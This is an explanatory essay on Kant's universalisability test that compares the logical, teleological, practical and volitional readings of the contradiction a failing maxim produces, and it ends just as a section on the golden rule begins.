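# Kant's universalisability test and the ethics of killing and eating

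## What does Kant's test ask, and why should pure reason be able to answer it?

Universalisability is the requirement that people act only on principles that everyone could act on. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) turned this requirement into a test in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). To use the test, a person states the principle they are acting on and asks whether they could will it as a law for everyone. Kant thought that any sane adult already uses this test, mostly without being able to state it, and that using it well takes no special knowledge of the world. He applied it to suicide and lying promises, among other cases. Later philosophers have applied it to killing and to eating meat, with much less clear-cut results.

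Pendlebury (2024), in *The Will of All in Kant's Groundwork*, illustrates the test with someone wondering whether to eat a piece of cake that nobody else wants, because it looks delicious. The test is to imagine a world in which everyone, as a matter of course, eats unwanted cake for that reason. Such a world is easy to conceive and much like ours. The person can also will that world while eating the cake, since other people's habit of finishing unwanted cake doesn't interfere with the plan, so eating it is permissible.

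In Kant's test, you imagine a world in which people in your circumstances do what you are doing, for your reason. If you are eating cake, the imagined world is not one in which everyone eats all the cake there is. Nor are you predicting that others will copy you.

### Maxims and imperatives

Kant calls the principle a person acts on a *maxim*. A full maxim includes the circumstances, the act and the purpose, in the form "In situation C, I will do A to achieve E." In the cake example, C is that nobody else wants the cake, A is eating it, and E is the pleasure of eating it.

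Kant's test applies to a maxim, which combines an act with its purpose, rather than to the act alone. Christine Korsgaard explains why in her introduction to the Cambridge edition of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1998), using three maxims about a weapon: I keep my weapon because I want it for myself; I keep your weapon because I want it for myself; I keep your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second maxim is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third, so its wrongness must lie in how the act and purpose go together. Korsgaard takes this to be what Kant means when he locates the morality of a maxim in its "form".

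A maxim is a principle that someone actually acts on, wisely or not. An imperative is a command of reason, and it applies to beings who can follow reason but do not always do so. (Kant remarks that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will.) Most imperatives are *hypothetical*: they bind only someone who wants a certain end. If you want to bake a cake, you must preheat the oven, but if you give up the cake, the imperative no longer applies. Hypothetical imperatives hold whether or not the end is good. Kant observes that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as means to their ends.

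"Wanting" here must mean more than wishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that to will an end is to commit oneself to it, and that there is nothing irrational in failing to pursue something one merely desires. But whoever wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the indispensable means in his power. Kant thinks this follows from the concept of willing. He also thinks that all human beings have their own happiness as an end by natural necessity, although nobody can say with certainty what it will consist in.

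A *categorical* imperative, by contrast, binds whatever one happens to want. Kant holds that there is only one, and he states it at 4:421 in the standard pagination: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. This is the Formula of Universal Law. He at once adds a second version, in which you are to act as though your maxim were going to become, through your own will, a universal law of nature. The second version is easier to use, because it gives the imagination something to work on. Following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the procedure into four steps, which come to this:

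1. State the maxim, with its C, A and E.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone in C does A for the sake of E, as reliably as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether you can even think of that world, with your own maxim at work in it, without contradiction.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on your maxim in that world.

A maxim that passes every step is permissible to act on. One that fails at step 3 shows a *contradiction in conception*, and one that fails only at step 4 shows a *contradiction in the will*.

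The words "at the same time" in the formula matter because a bad maxim need not be contradictory on its own. In the world as it is, a liar's plan may be coherent and work very well. The contradiction is supposed to arise when he wills the plan and the universal law together. Kant says that when we do wrong, we do not actually will that everybody should act as we do. We want the opposite rule to stand, but we allow ourselves an exception, perhaps "only for this once". On this account the test exposes exceptions that people make in their own favour, which is why Korsgaard can describe it, at least for duties to others, as a formal version of the question "What if everybody did that?"

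### From the idea of law to the formula

Why should Kant expect an answer from reason alone, without consulting anybody's desires or the lessons of experience? He argues for the formula twice.

The first argument, which ends at 4:402, starts from ordinary opinion about good conduct. A shopkeeper who charges a child the fair price because cheating is bad for business does the right thing, but we think better of someone who does it because it is right. The special worth of that person's action cannot lie in its results, since other causes could have produced them, or in the person's inclinations, since by hypothesis he would have acted without them. Kant reasons that once the hoped-for results and the inclinations are set aside, nothing remains to guide the will except the lawfulness of the action as such. He concludes that the only principle left for a good will is to rule out any maxim that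 one could not also will as a law for everyone.

The second argument, at 4:420–421, starts from the concept of a categorical imperative rather than the shopkeeper example. I cannot know what a hypothetical imperative requires until I know the end in question. A categorical imperative depends on no such end, and Kant concludes that I know its content at once. It requires that the maxim conform to the universality of law in general, because there is nothing else for the maxim to conform to. Korsgaard reaches the same conclusion by an easier argument. Suppose that we must keep promises because God wills it. That gives us a duty only if we must obey God, and this requirement is either unconditional itself or rests on a further one. If there are any unconditional requirements, the regress has to stop at principles that bind as laws in their own right.

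Many readers have thought that the last step in both arguments does not follow. Gaut and Kerstein (2011), in *The Derivation without the Gap*, call this the received view but dispute it. The step goes from the nearly trivial claim that a rational agent conforms to whatever laws hold for all rational agents to the quite different claim that he may act only on maxims he could will everyone to act on. W. D. Ross accepted universally valid moral principles but rejected Kant's formula, apparently without contradicting himself. Pendlebury makes the same point with the command "Do whatever Lytton Strachey would do in your situation." This command also does not depend on your purposes, and Kant appears to have said nothing by this stage of the book to exclude it.

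The most troublesome rival is an egoist who lies when he is in difficulties and admits that lying would be just as rational for anyone else in the same position. Marina (1998), in *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of the Categorical Imperative*, takes the case from Allen Wood and Henry Allison. The egoist's principle is to use means that are adequate to your ends. It is universal in the sense that it applies to every agent, but it does not require him to will that others lie. Allison thinks Kant can exclude the egoist only by adding a premise about freedom, which Allison finds in the later *Critique of Practical Reason*. Marina thinks Kant needs no extra premise. She argues that the egoist's principle looks unconditional because it depends on no particular desire, but that it still depends on a general desire to have one's desires satisfied. It is therefore a hypothetical imperative, and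 Kant had already set those aside.

Richard McCarty's *Conformity to Universal Law* (2015) defends Kant differently, arguing that an action conforms to universal law if its maxim could find a place in a coherent system of laws for human conduct. The critics take conformity to mean obedience to particular laws, and so complain that Kant has not told us which. McCarty compares Kant's idea to the assumption that nature is lawful, which scientists must make before they can discover any particular law. His earlier and fuller defence, *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of Universal Law* (2010), also relies on a teleological principle (one about purposes) that he thinks Kant's readers have neglected.

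Roughly, Marina's reply is effective against the egoist, but ruling out one rival does not show that universal willing is the only candidate left. McCarty's reply makes the step more natural, but it relies on a premise that goes beyond the bare idea of law.

Kant means the argument to show only what the supreme principle of morality would have to be if there is one, though his critics sometimes take it to claim more. He argues in the last part of the book that there is one.

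Kant leaves some role for experience. He writes that he needs "no well-informed shrewdness" to know whether his will is good, but his preface allows that moral laws call for a power of judgement "sharpened through experience" to recognise the cases they apply to. He could hardly deny this, because someone who did not know that people remember being cheated would have no idea what universal false promising would lead to. Pure reason is therefore supposed to supply the standard, but not every fact a person needs to apply it.

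### Four examples and two kinds of duty

Kant follows the formula with four examples. The first two are meant to fail at step 3. In the first, a man worn down by misfortune considers killing himself out of self-love, because a longer life threatens more pain than pleasure. Kant thinks a nature would contradict itself if the feeling that exists to further life also destroyed it, and he infers a duty to oneself. In the second, a man considers borrowing money by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. Kant says that if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he infers a duty to others.

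Kant means the other two to fail only at step 4. A well-off man has a useful talent but would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant grants that a world of such people could exist but denies that a rational being could will it, and he infers a duty to oneself. The last man is prospering, sees others in hardship, and resolves neither to harm nor to help them. The human race could survive under that law too, but whoever willed it would deprive himself of help he may one day need, so Kant infers a duty to others.

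At 4:424 Kant matches the two failures to two kinds of duty. A maxim that leads to a contradiction in conception violates a *perfect duty*, which leaves no choice about when to comply. For example, we must never make false promises. A maxim that leads to a contradiction in the will violates an *imperfect duty*, which requires us to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves some freedom in how and when to pursue it. The duty to help others, for example, forbids a policy of never helping but doesn't require us to spend every afternoon at it.

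The match is somewhat uncertain. Kant calls his division of duties provisional, and Korsgaard points out that in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* he seems to treat the duty not to kill oneself as perfect but also "wide", a label that the *Groundwork* reserves for imperfect duties. She therefore advises caution about the suicide example.

### The neglected talent

The talents example is the weakest of the four as Kant presents it. His whole argument is that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, because they are useful to him for all sorts of purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing. Nobody has the time or energy to develop every talent, and a sensible person picks a few. Worse, if rationality did require me to develop all my talents, neglecting them would already be irrational, and there would be no need to imagine that neglect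 as a universal law.

The encyclopedia's repair uses the two earlier claims about willing: I necessarily will my own happiness, and a rational agent wills the necessary means to his ends. Any normal human happiness depends on developed talents, some mine and many other people's. For example, I cannot enjoy playing the piano unless I have practised and somebody has learned to build pianos. I therefore cannot rationally will a world in which nobody ever develops any talent, and since the whole point of my idle maxim was enjoyment, it fails at step 4.

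This is a considerable improvement, because the argument now needs the universal law. A real idler can live very pleasantly on the skills of cooks and musicians, and his pleasures disappear only when everyone is idle. But the argument now depends on a fact about what human happiness normally requires, so it would be hard to use against a person who really wanted nothing beyond sunshine and fruit within reach. It also proves rather little, since it forbids a policy of developing no talents at all but leaves open which to develop and how far, though one would expect that much latitude from an imperfect duty. It is also odd that a duty to *oneself* should rest so heavily on the usefulness of other people's skills.

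### The Formula of Humanity

Kant also reaches this duty through the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means rational nature, the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reasoning, rather than membership of the human species. Kant calls beings that have this capacity persons and beings that lack it things.

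The word "merely" matters because we use one another constantly and could not live otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a taxi driver with a horse. I may use either to get across town, but I must treat the driver in a way he could agree to as a rational being, for instance by paying the price we settled on. The man who borrows on a false promise does not meet this condition, because the lender cannot share the purpose he is being used for. Imperfect duties require more than not misusing people. Kant says that neglecting my talents may leave my rational nature intact but does nothing to further it. Similarly, I do not fully treat others as ends unless I make their ends my own as far as possible.

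Kant maintains that his formulas are "only so many formulas of precisely the same law" and differ in how close they bring the law to intuition and feeling. In *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative*, Duindam (2023) defends the claim that they are the same law by substituting Kant's definitions into the Formula of Humanity. On those definitions, humanity is rational nature, which is the capacity to act on principles, and treating something as an end in itself means letting it limit every maxim one adopts. Duindam concludes that respecting this capacity in everyone means acting only on maxims that could serve as laws for that capacity in everyone, which is the Formula of Universal Law.

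The conclusion is attractive, but an opponent will reject the final substitution. Respecting a person's capacity to reason seems to demand more than being able to will one's maxim as a law, and some maxims seem to fail the first requirement while passing the second. Pendlebury cites Korsgaard's examples of killing out of revenge or hatred. The Formula of Humanity easily condemns these, but it is hard to find in them the kind of contradiction that the universal law test needs. Kant's later practice also raises a problem for the equivalence. Allen Wood, in the notes to his translation of the *Groundwork*, counts the ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* and finds that Kant connects only one, the duty to help others, with universal law. Kant derives the other fifteen, including the duty to develop one's talents, from humanity as an end in itself.

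One could answer that Kant's formulas serve different purposes. On Pendlebury's reading, morality consists in a harmony among the ends of all rational beings, and the universal law test is a tool for applying that idea to particular actions, so the book's larger argument may well survive even if the test is imperfect. But this is less help to someone making a decision, because Kant advises relying on the universal law formula as the strict method of moral judgement and using the others to make the law more vivid. That is bad advice if a murderer's maxim can pass the universal law test.

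## What is contradictory about a maxim that fails the test?

Whether a murderer's maxim can pass the test depends on what counts as failing it. Kant writes that the maxim of a false promise would have to contradict itself if it became a universal law, but he does not explain what would contradict what. Commentators have given several answers. The false promise is the best example for comparing these answers because nearly all of them account for it well.

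The borrower's full maxim is to get money, whenever he believes he needs it, by promising to repay a loan he knows he will never repay. Kant says that if this were a law, lenders would only laugh at such promises. He concludes at 4:422 that the law would "make the promise itself and the end to be accomplished by it impossible". He names two impossibilities here, promising and getting money by promising, and much of the disagreement is about which of them matters.

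Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, divided the existing interpretations into logical, teleological and practical. She found language in Kant to support all three and suspected that he had not noticed the differences, so she compared them mainly on philosophical grounds. She also set a limit on what an interpretation may assume. We cannot tell what would contradict a rational will until we know what a rational will contains, so every interpretation relies on some idea of rational willing. That idea must not already have moral content. Suppose we defined a rational being as one who opposes harmful consequences. Such a being could not consistently will universal false promising, since it would do harm. But Kant hopes to show in the last part of the *Groundwork* that rationality commits us to morality, and the definition would assume what he is trying to prove. (It would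 also concede John Stuart Mill's charge that the test is really about consequences.)

### The logical reading

On the logical reading, the borrower's act would be inconceivable under his own law. Promising is a practice that exists only as long as people generally acknowledge and follow its rules. It can survive some cheating, as it does now. But if everyone in need made false promises, lenders would stop accepting promises to repay. They would either stop lending or find another way to secure repayment, and such promises would cease to exist. The borrower is therefore trying to imagine a world in which he and everyone like him make promises of a kind that no longer exists. Korsgaard attributes versions of this view to Paul Dietrichson, J. Kemp and Allen Wood.

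The contradiction is that people would go on making promises in a world where promising has disappeared. The disappearance alone is not contradictory, because a world without promises is conceivable, and Hegel used the same kind of point against Kant.

James Furner objects that Korsgaard's description of the case seems to need a history of declining trust, whereas Kant says that the maxim would destroy itself as soon as it became a law. Kahn (2019), in *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature*, replies that the account doesn't need this history, because it is enough to suppose that everybody knows the law holds.

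Much of Kant's wording supports the logical reading, since he says that immoral maxims, as laws, would destroy themselves or could not even be thought. The contradiction is also a familiar kind that people can recognise without a special theory of rationality. But Kant's own example fits the reading less well, because we can easily conceive of a lender laughing at a borrower's assurances, as he describes. A defender can answer that words nobody would accept do not amount to a promise. That may be right, but then the contradiction depends on what we call a promise. If the word covered any solemn assurance, believed or not, there would be no contradiction, but the borrower's conduct would be just as bad.

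The logical reading also works only for acts that depend on a practice, which is why its defenders have so much trouble with killing. It covers only contradictions in conception, since a maxim such as never helping others can be conceived as a universal law without contradiction. Korsgaard observes that its defenders often end up with a utilitarian or teleological account of contradictions in the will. They then lose the advantage of relying on an uncontroversial notion of contradiction.

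### The teleological reading

At *Groundwork* 4:395, Kant adopts the principle that any organ that serves a purpose is the one best fitted to it. He uses it to argue that reason's natural purpose cannot be happiness, because instinct would have been a better guide to happiness. The simplest teleological reading extends this principle to kinds of action. The natural purpose of promising is to create trust and so make cooperation possible. Universal false promising would make promising a poor way to create trust, so a well-ordered nature could not contain it as a law.

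Kant does sometimes argue like this, as when he appeals to the purpose of self-love in the suicide example. But as Korsgaard points out, the simple version makes no real use of universal law. If a false promise is wrong because it misuses promising, one false promise is enough to show it. The simple version also requires a rational being to care about nature's purposes, and it is not clear why the borrower should.

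H. J. Paton gave a subtler version in *The Categorical Imperative* (1947). As Korsgaard reports it, Paton asks whether a will that aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could consistently will the maxim as a law of human nature. A purposive nature serves only as a model for that harmony. Paton admits that, in the false promise example, the loss of trust condemns the maxim only if we assume that keeping such promises, and the confidence this produces, are essential to the harmony.

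The argument depends mostly on that assumption. The borrower could agree that he ought to will some harmony of purposes but deny that it must include loans made on a promise alone. People might lend only against collateral, as pawnbrokers do.

Paton may also not be entitled to assume a commitment to harmony at all. He has some support in Kant, who rejects self-love as a basis for morality because it produces no harmony of purposes. Korsgaard agrees that pure reason aims at harmony, but she thinks that on Kant's view only morality tells us how to achieve it. If so, we cannot derive what morality requires from harmony. She adds that Paton has difficulty distinguishing contradictions in the will from contradictions in conception. A contradiction in the will would presumably be the loss of something that harmony needs, but Paton already uses that idea to condemn the false promise, which Kant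 treats as a contradiction in conception.

### The practical reading

Korsgaard's own answer is the practical reading. The borrower wants money and intends to get it by a false promise. If false promises became the standard way of raising money, nobody would lend on a promise, and he would not get the money. In willing both his maxim and a law that everyone act on it, he would be willing the defeat of his own purpose, which is a *practical contradiction*.

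On this reading, the test picks out actions that work only because they are exceptional. The lie succeeds because other borrowers mostly tell the truth, and Korsgaard sees this reliance on their honesty as one sense in which the borrower uses other people merely as means. The reading also explains why a maxim must include its purpose, since without one the universal law would have nothing to defeat.

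One might object that defeating one's own purpose is foolish rather than contradictory. Korsgaard's main argument answers this by explaining why, as Kant holds, whoever wills an end also wills the means:

1. To will an end is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about.
2. To regard oneself as the cause of something is to think of oneself as using the causal connections that lead to it.
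3. The causal connections available to an agent are his means.
4. Willing an end therefore already includes willing the means, in so far as the agent is rational.

At 4:417 Kant calls this conclusion analytic, or true by its concepts alone, so anyone who denies it contradicts herself. Someone might will an end, know that a necessary means is available, have no reason against using it, and still be unmoved. Korsgaard infers that this person really contradicts herself, though in what she wills rather than in what she believes.

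The borrower's contradiction is of the same kind. His maxim rests on the hypothetical imperative "if you want ready cash, make a false promise." This holds in the actual world, but it would not hold if his maxim were a universal law, because false promises would no longer get anyone cash. He therefore relies on false promises producing cash while also willing that they stop doing so.

The argument has a small gap, because a false promise is rarely the only way to raise money. The borrower might sell his watch, for example. His contradiction must therefore lie in relying on a particular means while willing that it fail, rather than in willing an end while rejecting an indispensable means. This still seems inconsistent, and perhaps more plainly so, because his maxim specifies that the money will come from the promise.

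The argument meets Korsgaard's condition about moral content, since the same notion of willing applies to both Kant's poisoner and his doctor. It does not yet explain why the borrower should care about an imaginary world. Korsgaard sketches an answer by comparing reasons with causes. If one event is sufficient to cause another, the connection between them must hold universally. Likewise, if wanting money is a sufficient reason for making a false promise, that connection must still hold when everyone acts on it, and it does not. The borrower may reply that he needs his method to work only where most people are honest, and that it works reliably there. Korsgaard admits that the full defence depends on Kant's later argument about autonomy, the idea that a rational being must act on its own conception of a law.

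The practical reading also has the advantage of using one notion of contradiction for both kinds of failure. In a contradiction in conception, the universal law defeats the purpose stated in the maxim, while in a contradiction in the will, it defeats a purpose essential to the will. Korsgaard's examples of essential purposes are the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends and its freedom to adopt new ones. A law of never helping others, for instance, would make the will less effective. She only sketches this account and does not establish which purposes are essential.

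Furner objects that Kant mentions the impossibility of the promise and the impossibility of the end side by side, whereas the practical reading uses only the end. Kahn has a good reply, which is that the end is impossible because the promise is. The logical reading, by contrast, gives some of Kant's words no role, because it doesn't use the end. Kahn adds that any maxim that fails on the logical reading must also fail on the practical one, because nobody can achieve an end by an impossible act.

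Furner's own proposal combines elements of all three readings. To find contradictions in the will, he examines the will of a hypothetical creator of nature rather than the agent's will. Kahn answers that a creator would not need help or better talents. Such a creator could will a law of never helping without contradicting anything else he willed.

Faviola Rivera-Castro makes a more serious objection to the practical reading. She argues that it explains contradictions in conception on the model of contradictions in the will, and so cannot clearly distinguish the two. The false promise illustrates the problem. Kant says that some maxims cannot even be *thought* as laws, but we can easily think of a world in which needy people try false promises and get nothing. Rivera-Castro prefers a revised logical reading, on which the maxim contains an assumption that could not be true if the maxim were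 a law. For the false promise, the assumption is presumably that a lender could believe the borrower.

Kahn replies that Kant does not discuss what maxims presuppose, and that it seems anachronistic to read him as looking for contradictions between propositions. He also rejects Rivera-Castro's claim that, on the practical reading, the test is merely whether I can act on my maxim while everyone else adopts it. These replies count more against Rivera-Castro's alternative than against her complaint. Korsgaard can distinguish the two kinds of failure by which purpose the law defeats, but what she calls a contradiction in conception still does not look like a failure of conception.

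### Willing two things at once

Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, reads the formula as a demand to be able to will two things at once: that the maxim be one's own principle, and that it be a universal law. If these two acts of willing would contradict each other, acting on the maxim is wrong. She calls this a *volitional self-contradiction* and argues that older readings put the contradiction in the wrong place. Commentators usually paraphrase the formula as a demand to act only on maxims that one can will as universal laws, leaving out the word *zugleich*, "at the same time".

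Her simplest example is someone who wills to eat chocolate while willing that nobody eat chocolate. "Nobody" includes that person, so this is a contradiction in the ordinary sense of willing A and willing not-A.

Kleingeld applies this to the false promise by assuming that everyone in the imagined world knows the law, and that a person who wills something also wills whatever he knows it necessarily and immediately implies. If borrower and lender both know that the borrower will not keep his word, no real promise takes place, a point Kant made about promise-breaking in lectures on natural law. The law therefore implies, without relying on a slow decline of trust, that nobody gets money by false promises. A borrower who willed both his maxim and the law would be willing that he get money this way and that nobody, including himself, do so.

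Kleingeld uses the same facts as the older readings, but for a different purpose. She argues that the impossibility of false promising makes the two volitions incompatible, and she locates the contradiction between those volitions rather than in the imagined world. Every failing maxim then produces a contradiction in the will, so she considers "contradiction in conception" a misnomer. She keeps Kant's distinction as one between two ways of producing a contradiction in the will. Some maxims could not be laws at all, while others could be laws but have content that makes it contradictory to will them both as one's own and as laws.

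Kleingeld has good textual evidence for her reading. Kant includes "at the same time" in his main statements of the principle in the *Groundwork*, the *Critique of Practical Reason* and the *Metaphysics of Morals*. At 4:424 he writes that in every violation of duty we would find "a contradiction in our own will" if we considered the matter from the standpoint of reason. Kleingeld also cites notes that Kant probably wrote in 1764–65, and connects them with Rousseau's contrast between the particular and the general will. In discussing theft there, Kant says that he wills something from a private perspective and rejects it from a public one. The notes are only suggestive, because Kant did not yet put the point in terms of maxims and laws.

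Kleingeld's account probably differs less from Korsgaard's than Kleingeld claims. She bases the difference on the claim that, for Korsgaard, a practical contradiction lies within the single act of willing the law. But Korsgaard uses the ordinary definition, on which a person's will is contradictory if she wills both x and not-x, or things that imply both. She also describes the borrower as willing the law and, "at the same time", the maxim itself. Kahn argues that the logical and practical readings both work by showing that one cannot will a maxim together with its universal version, so he doubts that Kleingeld's reading is materially different.

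### Objections and replies

Kahn also argues that Kleingeld's account makes the words "at the same time" superfluous. On her account, the borrower cannot will the maxim and the law together because the maxim could not be a law. But if he cannot will the law at all, saying that he cannot will it together with the maxim adds nothing. Mark Timmons takes up this objection. Michael Walschots and Stefano Lo Re similarly hold that the real problem with the false promise is that its law is inconceivable.

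Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, answers by comparing the borrower's maxim to a learner driver who cannot start the engine. The learner never drives, but he still fails the driving test, not a separate test of starting engines. Similarly, the maxim fails Kant's single requirement at an early stage. The passage at 4:424 supports her, because Kant says there that such maxims cannot be thought as laws, *let alone* willed as laws.

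However, Kleingeld accepts that we know the maxim fails as soon as we know that it cannot be a law, so the pair of volitions explains the failure but is not needed to detect it. Walschots also wonders what someone would be willing if they tried to will an incoherent law. They would not obviously be willing that *nobody* act on the maxim, as Kleingeld's contradiction requires.

Jens Timmermann agrees with Kleingeld that the words "at the same time" deserve more attention, but he still locates the contradiction in the imagined world. He argues that the agent must think of himself as part of that world and so must take his maxim into it. There, the borrower would find his plan for getting money useless. Kleingeld replied in 2021 that belonging to an imagined world does not oblige anyone to conduct the test there. Kant's characters ask their question in the actual world, before they act. The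 false promise is an especially difficult case for Timmermann, because if its law is inconceivable, there is no world for the borrower to enter. Where a law is conceivable, it makes little sense for someone already living under it to ask whether he can will that it *become* a law.

Timmermann instead looks for volitional contradictions in a wrongdoer's divided will. Kleingeld rejects this too, because wrongdoers want the rule to stand for everybody else, which is compatible with the exception they allow themselves. On her view, the contradiction arises only hypothetically, when someone asks whether he could will the same principle both for himself and as a law.

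Timmons defends his own logical reading. To deal with contradictions in the will, he adds the commitments of rational agents to the imagined world, so that a law of never helping conflicts with those commitments. Kleingeld objects that Kant's examples contain no such step. Timmons thinks that volitional contradictions belong in deliberation generally, where they put pressure on a person contemplating a wrong, and he identifies this pressure with conscience. Kleingeld replies that for Kant a bad conscience is the awareness of breaking a law, not of having inconsistent attitudes.

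Kleingeld's account has changed most in response to criticism about the prosperous man who never helps. In 2017 she gave him the long maxim of never helping others but wanting their help when he needs it for his own ends. This maxim easily produces a contradiction, because he wants help and his law rules it out. Her critics find it more natural to give him the short maxim of never helping, and it is harder to see what the law would contradict in that. Kahn observes that she has built the wish for help into the maxim, where defenders of the practical reading supply it from the agent's essential ends, and that her alleged advantage therefore disappears. Walschots argues that she must assume at least one essential purpose, happiness.

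Kleingeld had noticed the problem in 2017, and in 2023 she expanded her account to solve it. She argues that finite rational beings necessarily will the means to their actual and possible ends. Because they cannot predict what those ends will be, they necessarily will a general ability to achieve them, including useful skills and help when in need. Willing these means can therefore contradict willing a law of never helping. The same reasoning applies to neglecting one's talents. She cites a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:453) that concerns the short maxim. Kant starts there from the premise that everyone wishes for help when in need, and concludes that the maxim would conflict with itself if it were a universal law.

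The expansion solves the problem but loses some of the original account's appeal. On that account, a failing maxim contradicted *itself*, without any assumption about what rational agents must will. Now the law of never helping contradicts something outside the short maxim. Kleingeld denies that willing the means is an extra purpose, arguing that willing any end already entails it. But this differs only slightly from Korsgaard's "general effectiveness" of the will, and both philosophers now depend on Kant's claim at 4:417. Romero (2023), in *From volitional self-contradiction to moral deliberation*, classes Kleingeld and Timmons as formal interpreters, in contrast to those who require a robust conception of rational agency. After the expansion, Kleingeld fits less well in the formal group.

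On balance, the practical and volitional readings are the most promising, because each applies a single notion of contradiction to both kinds of failure. All four readings condemn the false promise, so that example gives no reason to prefer one. The choice matters more for violence, where Kleingeld claims that her volitional reading does better than Korsgaard's practical one. The table compares the four readings.

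| Reading | Where the contradiction lies in the false promise | Contradiction in conception | Contradiction in the will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | In the imagined world, where people make promises that cannot exist | The act is inconceivable under the law | Needs a different account; Timmons adds the commitments of rational agents to the imagined world |
| Teleological (Paton) | Between the law and a harmony of purposes that depends on trust | An action no longer suits its purpose | The harmony lacks some good it needs, which is hard to keep distinct |
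| Practical (Korsgaard) | Between the law and the borrower's purpose of getting money | The law defeats the purpose in the maxim | The law defeats a purpose essential to the will |
| Volitional (Kleingeld) | Between willing the maxim as one's own and willing it as a law | The maxim could not be a law, so one cannot will both | The maxim could be a law, but willing the law contradicts willing the maxim or the means to one's ends |

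## Is the test a hidden appeal to consequences or self-interest?

People who ask "What if everybody did that?" usually mean that the result would be bad. If Kant means the same, his test is a roundabout way of judging actions by their consequences. John Stuart Mill made this accusation in the first chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that philosophers who claim to know moral principles independently of experience still need utilitarian arguments whenever they argue at all, and he used Kant as his example. According to Mill, Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to find a contradiction in all rational beings adopting the most immoral rules, and shows only that the consequences would be "such as no one would choose to incur".

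Two decades earlier, in his essay on the basis of morality, Arthur Schopenhauer had made the more hostile charge that Kant's test relies on the agent's own interests. He argued that the only reason I cannot will a law of injustice or hard-heartedness is that I might one day be its victim. Someone who trusted in his superior strength and never imagined being a victim could will such a law. Schopenhauer concluded that Kant's imperative is implicitly hypothetical and based on egoism. He also argued that injustice is conceivable as a law of nature, since the rule of the stronger already prevails among animals and between states.

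Mill states Kant's principle as a demand to act on rules that all rational beings could adopt as law, which leaves out the agent's will and therefore any contradiction in the will. Mill's charge that the test appeals to consequences also does not apply to the practical reading of the false promise, on which a universal law of false promising would defeat the borrower's own plan whether or not lenders would be worse off. Korsgaard adds that what a person can will is not a matter of taste, since Kant expects everyone to reach the same conclusions about duty.

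The charges are harder to answer in the case of refusing to help, because there Kant openly mentions the agent's future needs.

### The refusal of help, step by step

Kant's argument about the prosperous man at 4:423 is compressed, but with the help of his remarks about willing ends it runs as follows:

1. The man's maxim is roughly: when others need help that I could give, I will leave them to manage alone, so that I can get on with my own life.
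2. He imagines that everyone follows this maxim as if by a law of nature. People in this world don't rob one another, but they never help.
3. He can conceive of this world. Kant even prefers it to one in which people chatter about sympathy and cheat whenever they can. (As Kleingeld notes, Kant must be thinking only of adults, since children would not survive.)
4. The man has limited powers. He has ends now and will adopt others that he cannot foresee, and he may need other people's help to achieve some of them.
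5. A rational being who wills an end also wills the means. The man therefore wills that help be available if he ever needs it.
6. In willing the law, he would be willing that nobody ever help him, which conflicts with step 5.

Kant says in step 5 that the man *wishes* for help, although he doesn't need any now. Kleingeld takes this wish to be a disposition to will something if certain circumstances arise, rather than an idle longing.

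### Is this just prudence?

A prudent man would weigh how likely he is to need help, and how much it would be worth to him, against what he would have to give other people in the meantime. If he were rich and healthy, he might decide that a world without help suited him. Kant's argument relies only on the possibility that he will need help, however unlikely that is.

A prudent man would also have no reason to consider the imagined world, because his refusal to help will not bring it about. In the real world he can turn others away and still be rescued when he falls through the ice. A purely self-interested man would choose this combination, which Kant forbids. Kant uses the imagined world to examine the man's will rather than to warn him that he will suffer for his meanness.

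Schopenhauer could accept all this and still say that self-interest determines what the man can will, even if it gives him no motive to obey. Kleingeld's account offers a good answer, which is that anyone who wills an end, selfish or generous, must also will the means to it. A doctor who runs a free clinic needs volunteers and donors, so she too would frustrate her own end by willing a law that no one ever helps others. The argument therefore appeals to an interest in being able to act at all, rather than in one's own comfort.

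This reply does not address the man who trusts in his own strength. In the Slate Star Codex blog post *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014), Scott Alexander describes a selfish tycoon who is content that nobody should help the needy, because he will never be one of them. A Kantian should answer that the tycoon cannot know this. He could lose his fortune, or lie unconscious at the roadside, where money is no use to him. Alexander instead tries universalising the tycoon's way of choosing maxims, so that everyone else also picks rules to suit themselves. But he then imagines a tyrant powerful enough to kill anyone who objects, and falls back on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Kant has no such device in this example, so he has to rely on the fact that no human being, however powerful, is safe from needing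 others.

A harder case is someone who would rather fail than be helped, and whose maxim is neither to give help nor to accept it. Kleingeld thinks this maxim is irrational, because the person sets himself ends while rejecting means that those ends may require. But a rational person can also abandon an end when the means are unacceptable, and this person may value independence more than any project he would have to give up. Kleingeld suggests that someone who put independence above all his moral duties would have what Kant calls a passion, which is a form of evil. She may be right, but her point presupposes moral duties, and the test still has to establish the duty to help.

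The derivation therefore depends on the facts that human beings have limited powers, cannot foresee all their ends, and cannot buy or make everything they need. In Kant's view, God makes something actual just by willing it, so steps 4 and 5 would not apply to him. This means the duty to help does not follow from the idea of a rational being alone.

A hypothetical imperative no longer binds a person who gives up the end it serves. The duty here depends instead on people being finite and dependent, which nobody can give up. Kant can therefore maintain that it is categorical for human beings, although it would not bind an invulnerable being.

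### The golden rule

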